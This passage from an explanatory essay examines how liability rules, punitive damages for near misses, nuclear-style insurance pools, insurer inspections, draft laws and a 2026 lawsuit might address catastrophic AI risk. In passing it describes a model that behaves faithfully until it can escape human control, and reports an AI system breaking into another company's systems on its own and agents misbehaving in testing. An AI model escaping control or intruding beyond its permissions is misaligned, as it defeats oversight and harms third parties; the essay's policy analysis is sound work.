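Other assumptions could change the results in either direction. The model leaves out any new jobs that AI creates and any drop in investment caused by higher taxes. The 60% figure for running costs is based on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins. Nayebi also finds that the payment would be easier to fund if a few companies dominated the market, because they would earn larger profits, but does not treat this as an argument for monopoly.

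### Negligence and strict liability

With liability, the government does not have to estimate a disaster's probability in advance, because a court sets the damages after the harm occurs. The company still has to guess how likely it is to be sued, but it knows more about its own models than a tax office does.

Under negligence, the usual rule in American injury law, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. By a well-known test from a 1947 case about a loose barge, a company that skipped a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

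Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but its new model still has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, and the developer expects to earn $50 million from the release. It would owe nothing under a negligence rule, so it would release the model. If it were strictly liable, it would expect to lose $50 million overall, so it would wait.

Strict liability also spares the court from deciding what reasonable care means for a technology that experts do not fully understand. Its main drawback is that it may discourage useful models. A model that helps scientists find new drugs benefits many people who never pay the developer, and a company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may be too cautious. Under either rule, the victim still has to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if a criminal used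 several models.

### A company worth less than the harm

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $1 trillion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage:

- The expected loss to society is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
- The most the company can pay is $1 trillion, so it expects to bear 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion.

A precaution that cost $30 billion and removed the danger would be a bargain for society, but the company would lose money by taking it. The company would also have no financial reason to make the disaster smaller unless it could bring the damage below $1 trillion. For example, cutting the damage to $5 trillion would be worth $50 billion to society and nothing to the company.

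The true gap is probably larger. Much of a developer's value comes from expected future profits, which would vanish after a disaster, so victims could not collect anything like $1 trillion.

### Punishing near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by law professor Gabriel Weil, suggests collecting some of this money before the disaster. Weil would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains that the harm must be small enough that the company can pay for it without going bankrupt.

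In the example above, the company escapes $90 billion of the expected loss. If the same weakness had a 10% chance of causing a near miss first, closing the gap would require a court to charge the company $900 billion for the near miss (0.1 × $900 billion = $90 billion). At a 5% chance, the charge would be $1.8 trillion, which the company could not pay. So the proposal can close the whole gap only if near misses are fairly likely, which in this example means a chance of at least 9%.

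Weil accepts that it would not deter disasters that are unlikely to produce near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes such a case, in which a model serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. This is one of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers.

Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes basing damages on how closely the small harm and the catastrophe are linked, so that damages are high when preventing one would also prevent the other. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that link, along with the probability and cost of a catastrophe that never happened, and each side would hire experts to argue for estimates in its favor.

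American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, the limit would be around $90 million, a ten-thousandth of the $900 billion in the example. Congress could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit. The proposal would therefore add a useful penalty for carelessness, but one far below the full cost of a catastrophe.

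### How nuclear operators share the bill

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American reactor owners insure themselves and one another, but also limits what they can owe. The current limits come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Code of Federal Regulations:

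| Layer | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | A further 5%, or about $750 million in total |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | None set |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, in equal shares for each large reactor. They owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The first layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor.

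The costs of the worst American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, stayed within these limits. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. An American accident on that scale would exhaust the pool several times over.

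The second layer gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up a body that inspects plants and spreads lessons between them. A similar pool might encourage AI developers to watch one another, but there are far fewer developers than reactors. If six developers each owed up to $20 billion after a disaster, together they would pay at most $120 billion, or 1.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

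Copying the liability limit would be a mistake. Congress set the limit to attract private money to a new industry, whereas AI developers already raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. A legal limit would also give them even less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

### What insurers could check

Insurers can sometimes act as inspectors. Since 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company has sent engineers to examine the boilers it insures, because it loses money when one explodes. Insurers of an AI developer could make several checks before setting a price:

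- They could hire attackers to try to steal the model's weights.
- They could measure how long skilled testers need to get round the model's safeguards.
- They could stage a drill to see how quickly staff can stop a model that is misbehaving.
- They could read the company's records of incidents and near misses, and refuse to pay claims if it had hidden any.

A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began selling cover along these lines in 2025, with its own safety standard and outside audits. Its customers are mainly companies that use or sell AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Traditional insurers have been warier. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several had asked American regulators to let them leave AI out of ordinary business policies.

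Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about AI. A fault in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a fire usually damages one building. Insurers also have little past data for calculating premiums.

The limited-assets problem also applies to insurers. An insurer whose payout was capped at $500 million would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $500 million or $10 trillion, so it would focus on preventing common, moderate losses. Insurance could improve protection against theft and ordinary software faults, but it is a poor defence against the worst outcomes. Compulsory cover would at least ensure that victims of a moderate accident caused by a small developer received some compensation.

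### New liability rules in Congress and Europe

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that ChatGPT broke into another AI company's systems on its own in July 2026. Under the clause, a developer would probably have to pay for such a break-in. It is less clear that the clause would cover a criminal who deliberately used a model to attack a bank, because the user would have intended the attack.

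Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed details of their models (VentureBeat, 2025, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). The RISE Act would help the public only if the disclosures prevented more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

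At least one frontier developer has endorsed liability for severe harm, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that the developer's policy blueprint offered a single principle and no workable standard.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and AI agents that misbehaved during testing have revived calls for new rules (Jahangir, 2026, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). A separate EU law on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It lets people claim for injury or damaged property without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective. Businesses cannot claim under it, so it would not help a company whose systems an AI agent had hacked.

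### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson. Such an order would avoid the limited-assets problem because it would take effect before the harm occurred.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. It quotes the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe. As of mid-November, no company had filed a response.

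The plaintiffs face two legal hurdles. The first is that a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. They may be able to meet this requirement, because California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it spent resources responding to the practice. The second is harder to overcome, because the law mostly borrows its standards from other laws, and none of them plainly forbids building superintelligence. The plaintiffs could argue that the practice is unfair even if no other law bans it, but a state judge may hesitate to stop a whole industry's most advanced work on that basis while Congress is debating how to regulate it.

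Even if the suit fails to stop anything, surviving the early motions may be enough to make the companies hand over internal documents about the risks, much as General Motors did over its ignition switches. The suit could also do some harm, because executives who see their warnings quoted in a complaint have a reason to stop giving them in public.
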